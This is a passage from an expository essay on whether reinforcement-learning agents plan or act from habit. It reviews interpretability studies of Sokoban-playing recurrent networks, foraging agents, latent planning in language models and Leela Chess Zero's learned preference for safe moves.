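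The change created a new problem by making even the ordinary agent with cached values seem to take account of rare transitions. When the agent's values strongly favour one action, that action is usually correct, and correct choices more often lead to rewarded common transitions and unrewarded rare ones. The agent tends to repeat its choice after such trials because its values already strongly favoured that choice, not because it used the transition. Controlling statistically for whether each choice was correct removes this effect.

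These corrections do not detect more sophisticated habits. For example, an agent can follow a rule based only on the previous trial, choosing A after a reward in room *a* or no reward in room *b*, and B otherwise. If it chooses A, lands in room *b* by chance and earns a reward, it chooses B next, as a planning agent would, but without considering where either action leads. While the same room stays better, the rule picks the right action 80% of the time and earns a reward on about 61% of trials, slightly more than ordinary cached values do.

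Researchers can still detect this rule by looking further back, because trials before the last one have no influence on it. That method fails for another of Akam and colleagues' agents, which uses all its past rewards to estimate which room is currently better, then chooses A if it is *a* and B if it is *b*. This agent earns about as much as the planner, and the influence of earlier trials fades gradually for both. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart only by fitting detailed models to the agents' choices.

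One remedy is to reverse the transitions occasionally, so that A starts leading mostly to room *b*. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes such a task, designed to break the lasting connection between where rewards appear and which first action is right. But an agent with enough practice might learn to estimate both which room is better and which way the transitions currently run. It would then need only four responses, one for each combination.

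### Networks that learn to learn

Practice on that scale is normal for artificial networks. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018) used a model-free method to train a recurrent network, which feeds its activations back into itself. The network's input included its previous action and reward. Training slowly changed the weights across many related tasks. This produced a second learning algorithm that runs entirely in the network's activations, which adapt within a single task.

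DeepMind (2018) describes one of its own tests, based on Harry Harlow's experiments with monkeys in the 1940s. The monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food. After practising with many pairs, they needed only one try with a new pair to know which object to choose. In the example with two levers, a network that has learned the same skill could stop pressing L after a single press brought less reward than expected, without any change to its weights.

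In the two-step task, Wang and colleagues' network showed the planner's pattern even though its training was model-free. This clearly shows that a network's behaviour may not match the name of its training method, but it is weaker evidence of planning. The agent that estimates which room is better shows much the same pattern and earns as much reward, so there is no obvious reason for training by reward to produce a planner instead. Four years later, researchers who trained recurrent networks on this task still said it was unclear which algorithm such training produces.

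### Agents that learn when to plan

Engineers can avoid this uncertainty by building the two parts separately. In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) combined a reactive policy, which produces an action immediately, with a planner that uses an accurate world model. They used model-free reinforcement learning to train a third component that selects which of the two to use.

The reactive policy consists of four networks trained to imitate the planner on half of the tasks. The networks mostly agree on familiar tasks but tend to disagree or give uncertain outputs on unfamiliar ones. The deciding component receives this uncertainty, the distance to the goal and its own previous decision, along with a short history of all three. It can let the reactive policy make one move or have the planner make a short, medium or long plan. Each move takes 1 unit of time and planning takes half a unit per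 step, so a ten-step plan takes 15 units to make and carry out. The agent carries out each plan without checking it along the way.

Labiosa and Hanna compared this agent with agents that always react or always make plans of the same length. In every task, the best of these fixed strategies was to plan, but the best plan length varied. The table gives the average time per attempt.

| Task | Learned switching | Always reacting | Best fixed planner | Time saved over best planner | Decisions to react |
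|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing boxes | 24.3 | 133.0 | 44.7 | 46% | 44% |
| Key and door | 25.1 | 135.2 | 27.2 | 8% | 24% |
| Robot arm | 12.2 | 132.4 | 30.0 | 59% | 77% |
| Maze | 19.3 | 56.2 | 24.5 | 21% | 51% |
| Open navigation | 39.6 | 140.8 | 41.2 | 4% | 20% |

The last column gives percentages of decisions. A decision to react produces one move and a decision to plan produces several, so planning controls a larger share of the moves than of the decisions.

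The uncertainty signal was important in the box-pushing task, where a wrong push can make success impossible. Without the signal, the average time tripled to 73.9. Without the history, it rose to 110.7, so simply planning whenever the four networks are unsure would probably not have worked as well. The agent also planned less when planning carried a higher penalty. When Labiosa and Hanna added a little randomness to the outcomes of moves, the share of decisions to react rose from about 45% to 70%, and the share of long plans fell from about 20% to 5%. This makes sense because errors build up in a long plan that the agent doesn't check.

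In a further experiment on three of the tasks, the reactive policy kept learning from the planner's actions. The agent planned less and less until it only reacted. This resembles the shift from planning to habit in Daw, Niv and Dayan's theory, but here the agent learned its habits from the planner's actions.

The planner has a perfect world model, so these gains are larger than one could expect from an agent with a learned model. A more basic limitation is that the uncertainty signal rises when a situation looks unfamiliar, but not when a familiar situation has new consequences. If the food from lever L becomes worthless but the lever looks the same, all four networks will still favor pressing it with high confidence. The deciding component would have to detect from its history that results were poor, and Labiosa and Hanna leave open whether it can track a reactive policy that gets worse.

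### Whether two categories are enough

When an agent has a separate planner and reactive policy, the division between habit and planning is literal, and one can count how often each part acts. There is also some evidence that learning tends to produce this division. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes a network with two pathways. Training pushes one pathway to stay simple, so it learns default responses, while the other learns to depart from them when a goal requires it. In the two-step task, the simple pathway shows the pattern expected from cached values, and the other shows the pattern expected from planning. But the designers built in both pathways, so this does not show that an undivided network would separate into the same two parts.

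A scale from pure habit to pure planning is an improvement on two categories, but one number still cannot measure how much an agent plans. For example, an agent that looks one step ahead before relying on cached values adjusts if someone swaps the doors just ahead, but not if a reward several steps away disappears. An agent that uses a successor representation adjusts to the missing reward but not to the swapped doors, so neither agent is closer to planning in general.

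The terms "habit" and "planning" remain useful for describing how an agent makes a particular choice. To predict what the agent will do after conditions change, we need to know which information it stores, which it recalculates, and when.

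## Whether networks trained without a world model plan internally

Neither the behaviour of Wang and colleagues' recurrent network nor the theorem by Richens and colleagues settles whether a network trained without a world model plans. To find out, researchers have to look for a plan inside the network and see what happens when they change the plan. They have done this most thoroughly with agents that play Sokoban.

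### Sokoban and three signs of planning

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. Many mistakes are therefore permanent, and some look like good moves at first. For example, pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target earns an immediate reward but may block the only way to the other targets.

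Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained agents on 900,000 levels with four boxes each. The agents received 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for completing the level. They lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. The training was model-free, and the network had no built-in search procedure.

The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its memory has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for every square in each of its three layers. To update a square, a layer combines the values at that square and its immediate neighbours, using a small grid of weights called a kernel. It uses the same kernels everywhere on the board. Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, and each run is called a "tick".

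Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They asked whether, if a network imitates a planner almost perfectly, a definition of planning should exclude it because of how it works inside. They proposed that an agent that plans should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data and make good use of extra computing time.

The DRC agent did well on all three. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of levels it had never seen, while an agent that used an explicit world model to imagine possible futures solved 84%. With seven boxes instead of four, the DRC agent's performance fell by only 3.5%. When Guez and colleagues trained it on just 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on training levels. For a smaller version of the network, the gap was 33.5 points.

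One experiment tested whether extra thinking time helps the trained agent by making it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board doesn't change during these steps, so the agent gets no new information, but its network keeps running. The extra steps raised performance on medium-difficulty levels by about 5%. They did not help a simpler recurrent network whose memory was not laid out like the board.

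### Why behaviour left the question open

A high score on new levels is weak evidence of planning, since a large collection of good reactions might also generalise. A feedforward network, which has no memory between steps, solved 96% of the levels in the same comparison.

Improvement with extra thinking time is better evidence of planning, because an agent that only looks up a response has no use for the time. But a network can need time for other reasons. In a DRC network, most information travels one square per layer, so information about a wall on the far side of the board takes several updates to arrive. Extra updates would therefore help the network use information from the whole board, even if it only reacted to the current position.

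Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether the DRC agent really plans or relies on complicated learned heuristics. They count an agent as planning, even without an explicit world model, if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions.

### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC agent, which solved 97.3% of unseen levels. They then used probes to look for two pieces of information about each square: whether the agent will step onto it later in the level and from which direction, and whether the agent will push a box off it and in which direction. Both depend on the agent's future actions, so a probe can't find them from the current positions of the boxes alone.

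The simplest probe receives only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for one square. It has 160 weights, so it has little capacity to work out a solution itself. As a control, Bush and colleagues trained equally simple probes on the picture of the board. The probes trained on the network's activations did far better. On a scale where 1 is perfect, probes given a 3 × 3 patch of squares scored above 0.9 for every direction of a box push when trained on the activations, and about 0.4 when trained on the board.

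When Bush and colleagues drew the probe's predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They saw some routes grow forward from a box and others backward from a target, with several growing at the same time. In some levels, a longer route replaced an initial direct one because the direct route was impossible. In others, two boxes exchanged targets. The routes became more accurate when the agent had to stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks.

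The arrows are tied to places on the board rather than to time steps. Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network holds a list of moves, such as "left, left, up, right", by training probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the simple ones but did only slightly better than probes trained on the raw board. Arrows tied to places remain usable when the agent starts from a different spot, unlike the driver's memorised list of turns.

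### Changing the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues then changed the arrows. They designed levels with a short and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. In half of these levels the routes were for the agent to reach the boxes, and in the other half they were for pushing a box to its target.

A trained probe has a direction in the activations for each answer it can give. The researchers added the "never" direction at the squares of the short route and the direction for the appropriate move at the start of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then completed the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random directions of similar size. The table gives the success rates for 200 levels of each kind.

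| Layer changed | Agent takes long route | Same, random directions | Box takes long route | Same, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions sometimes worked because any disturbance on the short route can divert the agent from it. Their success varied enormously from one direction to another, while the learned directions worked reliably. After the change, the probes also showed a new route on squares the researchers hadn't altered, so the network had built a different plan around the altered arrows.

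Bush and colleagues also built 200 levels in which a box stands beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns a point but seals the corridor. The agent failed all 200 levels without thinking time, but solved the vast majority with a few extra steps to think. The researchers then gave it no extra steps but inserted an arrow that led into the corridor, or one that pushed the near box out of the way. Either change could make the agent solve levels it otherwise failed, although success depended on the layer. The extra steps therefore seem to help the network complete its plan, not just take in the board.

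The arrows also appeared at about the same point in training as the benefit from thinking time. In snapshots from the first 50 million of 250 million training steps, the agent gained reliably from standing still only once the probes could read its final layer well. This is weaker evidence than the interventions, because two abilities can improve together without one causing the other.

The weakest part of the case for internal planning is the evidence that the network evaluates routes. Bush and colleagues infer evaluation from examples in which a better route replaces a bad one, but these examples don't show why the network dropped the bad route.

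### How the network builds and discards routes

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found much of the missing mechanism by examining the weights of another DRC network, trained for two billion steps. The network has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one number per square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that many can be read without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value at a square means that the agent will push a box right from there. They classified 59 channels as path channels, which hold the routes of the boxes and the agent. Some cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network can represent two boxes crossing the same square in different directions at different times.

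To test this classification, researchers erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step, then let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by 10.5%. Group size does not explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the rate by 41.3%. The network therefore relies on a plan it carries from one step to the next, rather than planning from scratch before every move.

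The kernels that connect the channels build this plan in several steps:

1. Kernels that respond to the picture of the board start short pieces of route next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Extension kernels lengthen each piece by one square at a time, forward from boxes and backward from targets. A "box right" kernel passes activation to the next square on the right, which is where the box would be after the push.
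3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop the route from growing through them. The extension kernels also carry these negative values back along the route and erase it as far as the last fork, where an alternative can then grow.
4. If two directions compete at the same square, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

Extension kernels contain part of a world model, because they encode where a push moves a box. The network learned them because they helped it earn reward, without being given this information or trained to predict the next state.

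Taufeeque and colleagues tested the erasing step by making negative values at obstacles positive. In one large level, the network then planned a route straight through a wall. Across 512 levels, the change prevented the erasure in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses. To test the competition between directions, they used a level with two equally good routes. Both routes were active at first, but one soon suppressed the other. When the researchers removed the kernels connecting the two directions, both routes stayed active.

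These tests provide the evidence of evaluation that was missing. The network represents courses of action that it later rejects, some of them because they lead into an obstacle. This is planning, although the evaluation is crude. The path channels don't record how long a route is, even though each move slightly reduces the agent's reward. The network usually chooses the shorter of two routes because both grow at about the same speed, so the shorter one connects first.

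The researchers exploited this by giving the network two half-finished routes of 13 and 7 squares, each with two squares missing. The network completed both and chose the longer one, whose activation was stronger when it connected. When the longer route had three squares missing and the shorter one still had two, the network chose the shorter. It therefore tends to choose short routes without having a stored rule to do so, much as the chess program tends to bring its queen out early.

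Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as a mesa-optimiser, a term for a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. They acknowledge that their account is incomplete. It doesn't explain when the agent leaves one box to work on another, or why slightly changing an obstacle's shape or moving the agent one square can make the network switch to a route that isn't the best.

### A temporary plan and a learned procedure

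The experiments distinguish between the agent's plan for a particular level and the procedure that produces plans, both of which can be called "planning". The plan is in the activations, changes as the agent moves, and is of no use in the next level. The procedure is in the weights and is the same for every level.

Training by reward created the procedure, just as it creates habits. Taufeeque and colleagues tracked the kernels that make directions compete and found that they had formed after about 19 million steps, less than 1% of the training. The kernels then grew stronger but kept the same form. The network also runs the procedure on every board without first estimating whether planning is worthwhile, so its planning could itself be called a habit.

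A mistake in a plan affects one level, and the network may correct it at the next tick, but a weakness in the planning procedure affects every level where it matters. More planning may not help, because the agent would be using the same procedure.

The network shows such a weakness on large boards. It trained on 10 × 10 boards, including the surrounding walls. It could solve one winding level at 20 × 20 but failed when the researchers enlarged the level to 30 × 30 or 40 × 40. The routes faded before they met, because training had only required the extension kernels to cover short distances.

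Suppose each square passes on 80% of the activation it receives. After 10 squares, 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the signal is left, but after 40 squares only about 0.01% is. If the kernel were a fifth stronger, each square would pass on 96%, and almost 20% would survive 40 squares. The real network is more complicated, but the remedy was similar. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that update the network's memory by a modest factor, without any further training, and the agent solved the 40 × 40 level. (The part of the network that selects the move works only on boards of the original size, so on larger boards they used a probe to read the next action.)

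Strengthening the weights too much caused a different failure. The plan got stuck in a loop, and activations elsewhere on the board changed chaotically. A route has to last long enough to reach its target, but the network also has to be able to erase it.

### Other networks and other puzzles

Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more DRC networks, trained from different random initial weights, to check whether the first network's solution was unusual. All had path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same clear pattern of competition between directions.

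Bush and colleagues varied the DRC architecture. A network with one layer and nine ticks solved 84.9% of unseen levels, while one with nine layers and one tick, which is closer to a standard recurrent network, solved 94.2%. Both contained the same kinds of arrows, and changing the arrows redirected both agents. Five steps of thinking time let the nine-layer network solve 5.3% more of the medium-difficulty levels but the single-layer network only 0.8% more, so a small gain from thinking time doesn't rule out planning.

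Bush and colleagues also found early evidence of planning in a feedforward network with 24 blocks of layers. The network has no memory, so it has to build its plan from scratch before each move. The routes took shape from one block to the next. Probes read box movements best at around the tenth block and the agent's own movements best at around the sixteenth. Changing the arrows in the first block worked very well. But the network had a complete plan by the tenth block in only two of the four levels they illustrate.

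There is less evidence outside Sokoban. In a small version of Pac-Man, where the agent collects food in a maze while ghosts chase it, probes found little sign of a route for the whole episode, but they did find information about which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. The difference may arise because the ghosts make distant plans useless. Bush and colleagues call these results very preliminary, and they did not intervene on the network.

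All these agents see the whole grid from above, and most have a memory or internal layout that matches it. Networks with this structure are particularly well suited to extending a route square by square. Bush and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

In *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026) studied a simple recurrent network that doesn't need an overhead view. It applies the same block of weights several times before each action, so it can do more computation without more weights. Across 31 tasks, including puzzles and simulated robots, more repetitions generally improved performance, though only slightly in some navigation tasks. In Lights Out, where pressing a switch also flips its neighbours, the network with ten repetitions succeeded on 72.3% of training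 tasks on a 4 × 5 board. A feedforward network with about five times as many weights and twice as much computation succeeded on 0.3%. The amount of computation therefore can't fully explain the difference, and repeating the same operation seems to matter.

Better experience does not explain most of the gain either. Ghugare and colleagues trained an agent with five repetitions on data collected by an agent with only one, and it learned well even though the agent that collected the data had performed poorly. They also proved that on some tasks, a policy with too little computation can do perfectly in training and still fail on infinitely many longer versions.

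These agents chose better when they could compute for longer, which planning would explain. But Ghugare and colleagues did not look for plans inside them. In Lights Out, for instance, the network might have learned an efficient way to calculate which switches to press, without comparing possible sequences of presses.

### Foraging agents

A Sokoban agent has to look ahead or it gets stuck. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied a more forgiving task, in which an agent has to survive in an arena of 96 × 96 squares. It sees only a 9 × 11 window around itself. It has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators, and food patches run out for a while after it eats from them. Every episode takes place in a new arena.

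The agents were recurrent networks trained with a model-free method. In a new arena, they first made widening loops from their starting point, then travelled more directly between places where they had found food. A statistical model of their choices showed that their preferences among visited patches depended on several features of each patch's history. These preferences required memory, and agents without it did much worse.

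To look for planning, Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained a linear decoder to predict the agent's future position from the network's activations. In a later account, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) report that the decoder was accurate at least 50 to 100 steps ahead, which is a long way for this task, since the agents ate about once every 95 steps. The researchers regard this as a strong indicator of planning because nobody had trained the network to plan or given it a world model.

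But an agent's future can be predictable without a plan. If it walks the same circuit of food patches out of habit, its present position is enough to predict where it will be later. The decoder was also trained on the first three-quarters of each episode and tested on the last quarter, in the same arena, so it could have learned some of the agent's usual routes there. In addition, some of the agents were trained to keep track of their position relative to the starting point. This encourages them to encode the kind of spatial information that the decoder uses, though it doesn't train them to plan.

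Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by replacing the predicted destination in the network's activations with another food patch. A planning agent should then find a route there, as the Sokoban agent did when its arrows changed. No one has reported such an experiment on the foraging agents. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that an agent walking towards food might be planning its route, deciding from memory at each moment or following a simple heuristic. They suggest that whether an agent plans may not be a yes-or-no question.

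### Language models

Language models raise a similar question, because they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time but often produce sentences that seem planned. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) looked for plans that a model forms without writing them down. They required the model to have an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to write that word (forward planning) and to write a context that suits the word (backward planning).

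In one test, Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights completed sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". The smallest models always chose "a", and only the model with 14 billion weights reliably chose "an".

Hanna and Ameisen used auxiliary networks to break activations down into recognisable features, and found that features for "accountant" were active before the model had written the article preceding it. These features strengthened others that promoted "an". Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely, and amplifying them in cases where a model had failed made it much more likely. The same changes had almost no effect on sentences that needed "a", presumably because the model writes "a" by default.

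In another test, models had to continue a story in which five dogs became one. Some smaller models could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog", because the number didn't influence their choice of verb in time.

Rhyming couplets require looking further ahead. Earlier research found that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyming word in advance and shaped the line to lead up to it. The Qwen-3 models mostly used a simpler method, retrieving the sound of the first line's ending near the end of the second line and finding a word to match. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for that sound with features for another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases. But the words before the rhyme did not prepare for it any better, since the models were as likely to reach the new rhyme from the original line as from the altered one. The researchers found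 features that seemed to prepare a short phrase, such as "in the night", in only a small minority of couplets.

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models have "piecemeal planning abilities" and no single mechanism for planning. A model may plan ahead to choose between "a" and "an" but not to complete a rhyme, because choosing the article is easier and matters more often in training. The Sokoban network, by contrast, uses the same kernels on every level, but it has only one kind of problem to solve.

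Hanna and Ameisen define planning more loosely than Bush and colleagues did for Sokoban. If a model writes "an" because "accountant" is coming, a future word has affected the present one, but the model may not have compared "accountant" with any alternative. In that respect, it resembles an agent preparing to carry out a stored plan. The results also provide little evidence about much larger models, since planning increased with size throughout the range that Hanna and Ameisen tested.

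These results also don't show how reinforcement learning affects planning. Language models get most of their abilities from pretraining, where they learn to predict the next token of existing text. If a model wrongly predicts "a" during pretraining, the text still supplies "an", and the model continues from there. In reinforcement learning, a model usually continues from its own output, so a poor choice early on can spoil everything after it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this could put more pressure on a model to plan. They did not test the idea, which would require comparing the same model's internal plans before and after such training.

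## What happens when a learned preference conflicts with look-ahead

Changing the plan inside a Sokoban agent usually changed what the agent did. But a network can also find a good course of action and then choose a different one. The best-documented case is Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine based on a neural network. In thousands of positions, its network ranks a winning move first partway through its computation but ends up playing another move.

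### How Leela turns search into a quick response

Leela combines a network with a search. For any position, the network gives each legal move a probability (its policy) and estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. The search, a method called Monte Carlo tree search, then explores possible continuations one position at a time. At every position it follows the move with the highest value of

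$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{all}}}}{1+N}$$

$Q$ is the average result the search has found so far after that move, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. $P$ is the network's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of times the search has visited it, $N_{\text{all}}$ is the total number of visits to all moves in the position, and $c$ sets how much weight $P$ gets.

Suppose $c$ is 2 and the search has made 100 visits. A quiet move with a probability of 0.6 has had 60 visits and an average result of 0.1, so its total is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A sacrifice with a probability of 0.05 has had 3 visits and an average result of 0.5, so its total is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The search therefore visits the sacrifice next. Good results can outweigh a low initial probability from the network. When the search ends, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

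Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe how training feeds these results back into the network. Leela plays games against itself, and the policy learns to reproduce each move's share of the visits. If a search visits three moves 600, 150 and 50 times, the policy's targets are 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06. In the notation of the two-action agent, the update for the score of move A is

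$$h_A \leftarrow h_A + \alpha\,(p_A - \pi(A))$$

where $p_A$ is the move's share of the visits. The score stops changing once the policy matches the search, whereas a policy trained on reward alone keeps strengthening any action that pays.

Training on reward alone also gives the agent much less information. It learns only about the moves it made, and in chess only from whether it won the whole game. The search provides a target for every legal move in every position, including moves nobody played, because it has already compared where they lead. Reward still matters indirectly, since the network learns to estimate wins and losses from game results, and the search relies on those estimates.

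After this training, the network can suggest a strong move immediately, without search. This resembles a habit, because the planning took place earlier, when the search produced the training data. But a network trained to imitate a search in millions of positions might also learn to do some looking ahead itself.

### Look-ahead in a single pass

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that Leela's network does look ahead. They studied one version of the network, which had learned from searches run with an earlier version, and ran it without search. The network has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Components called attention heads carry information between squares.

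The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third move, counting each player's turn as one move. A network that looks ahead should have information about h4 before it chooses the knight move.

To test this, they altered each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, in a way that affected the strong network's choice but hardly affected the weaker one's. They then copied activations from the altered position into the original, one square at a time. Copying the activations for the third move's destination at layer 10 reduced the winning first move's probability by enough to turn 50% into 13%. Leaving aside the altered square and the first move's destination, even the most influential other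 square had a much smaller effect.

One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's destination. The network computes about 1.5 million numbers that control how much information passes between squares. When researchers set only the number for this connection to zero, the effect in more than 10% of puzzles was at least large enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. A simple probe could also identify the third move from the network's activations with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

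This was strong evidence of look-ahead, but only along one line of play and only in difficult positions that the network got right. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, as planning requires.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. Probes were less accurate for later moves, and the seventh seems close to the network's limit. How the network looks ahead also depends on the position. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and much less when the moves go to three different squares.

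Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Disturbing the squares in one line often made the network choose the other, so it seems to evaluate both. This behavior is closer to planning than what the earlier results showed.

### Reading a preference at every layer

Both studies concentrated on positions where look-ahead succeeds. Sandmann and colleagues asked whether look-ahead always determines the move. They used a method called the logit lens, which shows what the network would play if it stopped at an earlier layer. To read layer 8, for example, they switched off what layers 9 to 14 would add and passed the activations to the part of the network that produces move probabilities. The method has no weights of its own to train, so it can't learn to solve the puzzles itself.

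The results are weak but real chess players. On the Elo scale, which measures playing strength, the network reaches 993 after layer 5, 1,082 after layer 10, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 after its final layer. In most positions, its ranking of moves has little in common with the final ranking until about layer 12, so its preferences don't simply become firmer from layer to layer.

The researchers then looked for puzzles in which the network ranks the winning move first at some earlier layer but not in its output. They started from about 900,000 puzzles and removed easy ones, including those with an immediate checkmate. To make sure the network could continue the attack, they also required it to give every later move in the winning line a probability above 50% once the preceding moves had been played. This left 8,648 positions, which they call forgotten puzzles. Similar filtering produced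 23,601 puzzles that the network solved, so forgetting is not rare among difficult positions. It also occurs in Leela networks of other sizes.

### A checkmate that disappears

In one forgotten puzzle, the player to move can capture on f1 with the queen, which gives check and forces checkmate on the player's next turn. The table gives the probabilities of this move, two other queen captures that also give check, and the quiet move the network finally prefers.

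| Read after | Capture on f1 (wins) | Capture on h2 | Capture on g3 | Queen to c8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 15.0% | 0.02% |
| Layer 6 | 47.9% | 31.0% | 12.3% | 0.02% |
| Layer 11 | 60.3% | 23.3% | 6.3% | 0.06% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 0.07% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| Final layer | 5.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 37.0% |

The winning move ranks first from layer 0 onward. All the leading moves at layer 0 are queen captures, and the other two in the table lose the queen. A crude preference for captures would produce the same ranking, so the ranking is not evidence of look-ahead at that layer. The important change comes at layer 12, where the network distinguishes the winning capture from the ones that lose the queen. This layer also contains the attention head that Jenner and colleagues identified.

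The winning move's probability then falls sharply, to 5.8% in the final policy. That policy favours moving the queen to c8, which leaves the player losing by the equivalent of almost five pawns, according to the chess engine Stockfish. Setting the single number in the layer-12 head to zero cuts the winning move's probability further, to 1.0%, so look-ahead still supports the move but no longer enough to make it the first choice.

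The network's estimate of the player's chance of winning is just as odd. It is 1.4% before the capture and rises to 99.8% when the network is given the position after it.

### Whether look-ahead still works in these positions

Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the whole set, since one position could be a fluke. Copying activations from altered positions again had an unusually large effect at the third move's destination. By their criterion, look-ahead was present in 85.9% of the 5,597 puzzles suitable for this test. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles.

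These tests show that the network looks ahead, but not that looking ahead put the winning move first. A middle layer can rank the right move first for a poor reason, such as the preference for captures seen at layer 0. A further test therefore used 2,068 puzzles in which look-ahead was present and the winning move still came first at layer 13, just before the final layer. Setting the one number in the layer-12 head to zero removed the move from first place in 29.9% of these puzzles, compared with only 9.8% when the head's other 4,095 numbers were set to zero. Setting the one number to zero and also cutting the corresponding connection in a second head raised the figure from 29.9% to 44.4%.

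In at least those cases, look-ahead was needed to keep the winning move ranked first. The true share is probably higher, because the same information can pass through other paths. But one can't conclude that look-ahead had found the solution in all 8,648 positions.

The tests also helped locate where the network drops the winning move. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, that move still ranks first after the final layer's attention heads have acted. The remaining feed-forward step, which processes each square's activations separately, then replaces it with another move.

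### The shift towards safe moves

Of the puzzles where the network drops the winning move, 87.3% involve giving up material, and most of the winning moves are checks or captures. In 68.3% of cases, the network replaces the winning move with a quiet one.

To measure this tendency in ordinary chess, Sandmann and colleagues used four scores from an old version of Stockfish: the safety of the player's own king, the vulnerability of the opponent's king, and each side's threats. They calculated how much each legal move would change a score, then averaged the changes, weighting them by a layer's move probabilities. For example, suppose one move makes the player's king 20 points safer and another makes it 40 points less safe. A layer that gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 has an average of 6 − 28 = −22. A later layer that gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an average of 16 − 8 = +8,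 so it favours safety more.

Across 10,000 positions from computer games, early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, while late layers increasingly favoured protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats. The four scores are only human descriptions of what the network tends to do, and the researchers have not worked out how its weights produce this behaviour.

### Weakening the preference

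The shift towards safety might accompany the loss of the winning move without causing it. To test this, the researchers used ordinary positions, not puzzles, to calculate which direction in the activations most strengthens the network's tendency to reduce the opponent's threats. They then pushed the activations at layer 13 in the opposite direction, by the same amount on all 64 squares.

With this change, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Its success rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles rose from 88.6% to about 92.5%, with 519 newly solved and 129 newly failed. Pushing in random directions helped far less.

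However, the same change also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. The logit lens detected no finished solution that the network could have recovered for these puzzles. Making the network play more boldly may help with puzzles in general, because their answers are often checks, captures and sacrifices.

Sandmann and colleagues tested a version of this objection by checking whether scores that tracked such moves more closely also worked better. The relationship was only moderate, and three of the four safety scores worked better than it predicted, especially the one for the opponent's threats. A further experiment fits their explanation well. When they pushed the network towards attack as early as layer 2, the probability of the winning move changed little in the middle layers, and about three quarters of the improvement came in the final layer. The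 push had mainly weakened the step that drops the move, rather than producing a better solution earlier.

This is convincing evidence that a learned preference for safety causes many of the failures. The evidence would be stronger if cutting the look-ahead connection removed the benefit of the push, because that would show that the recovered moves depend on look-ahead.

### A sensible preference that sometimes errs

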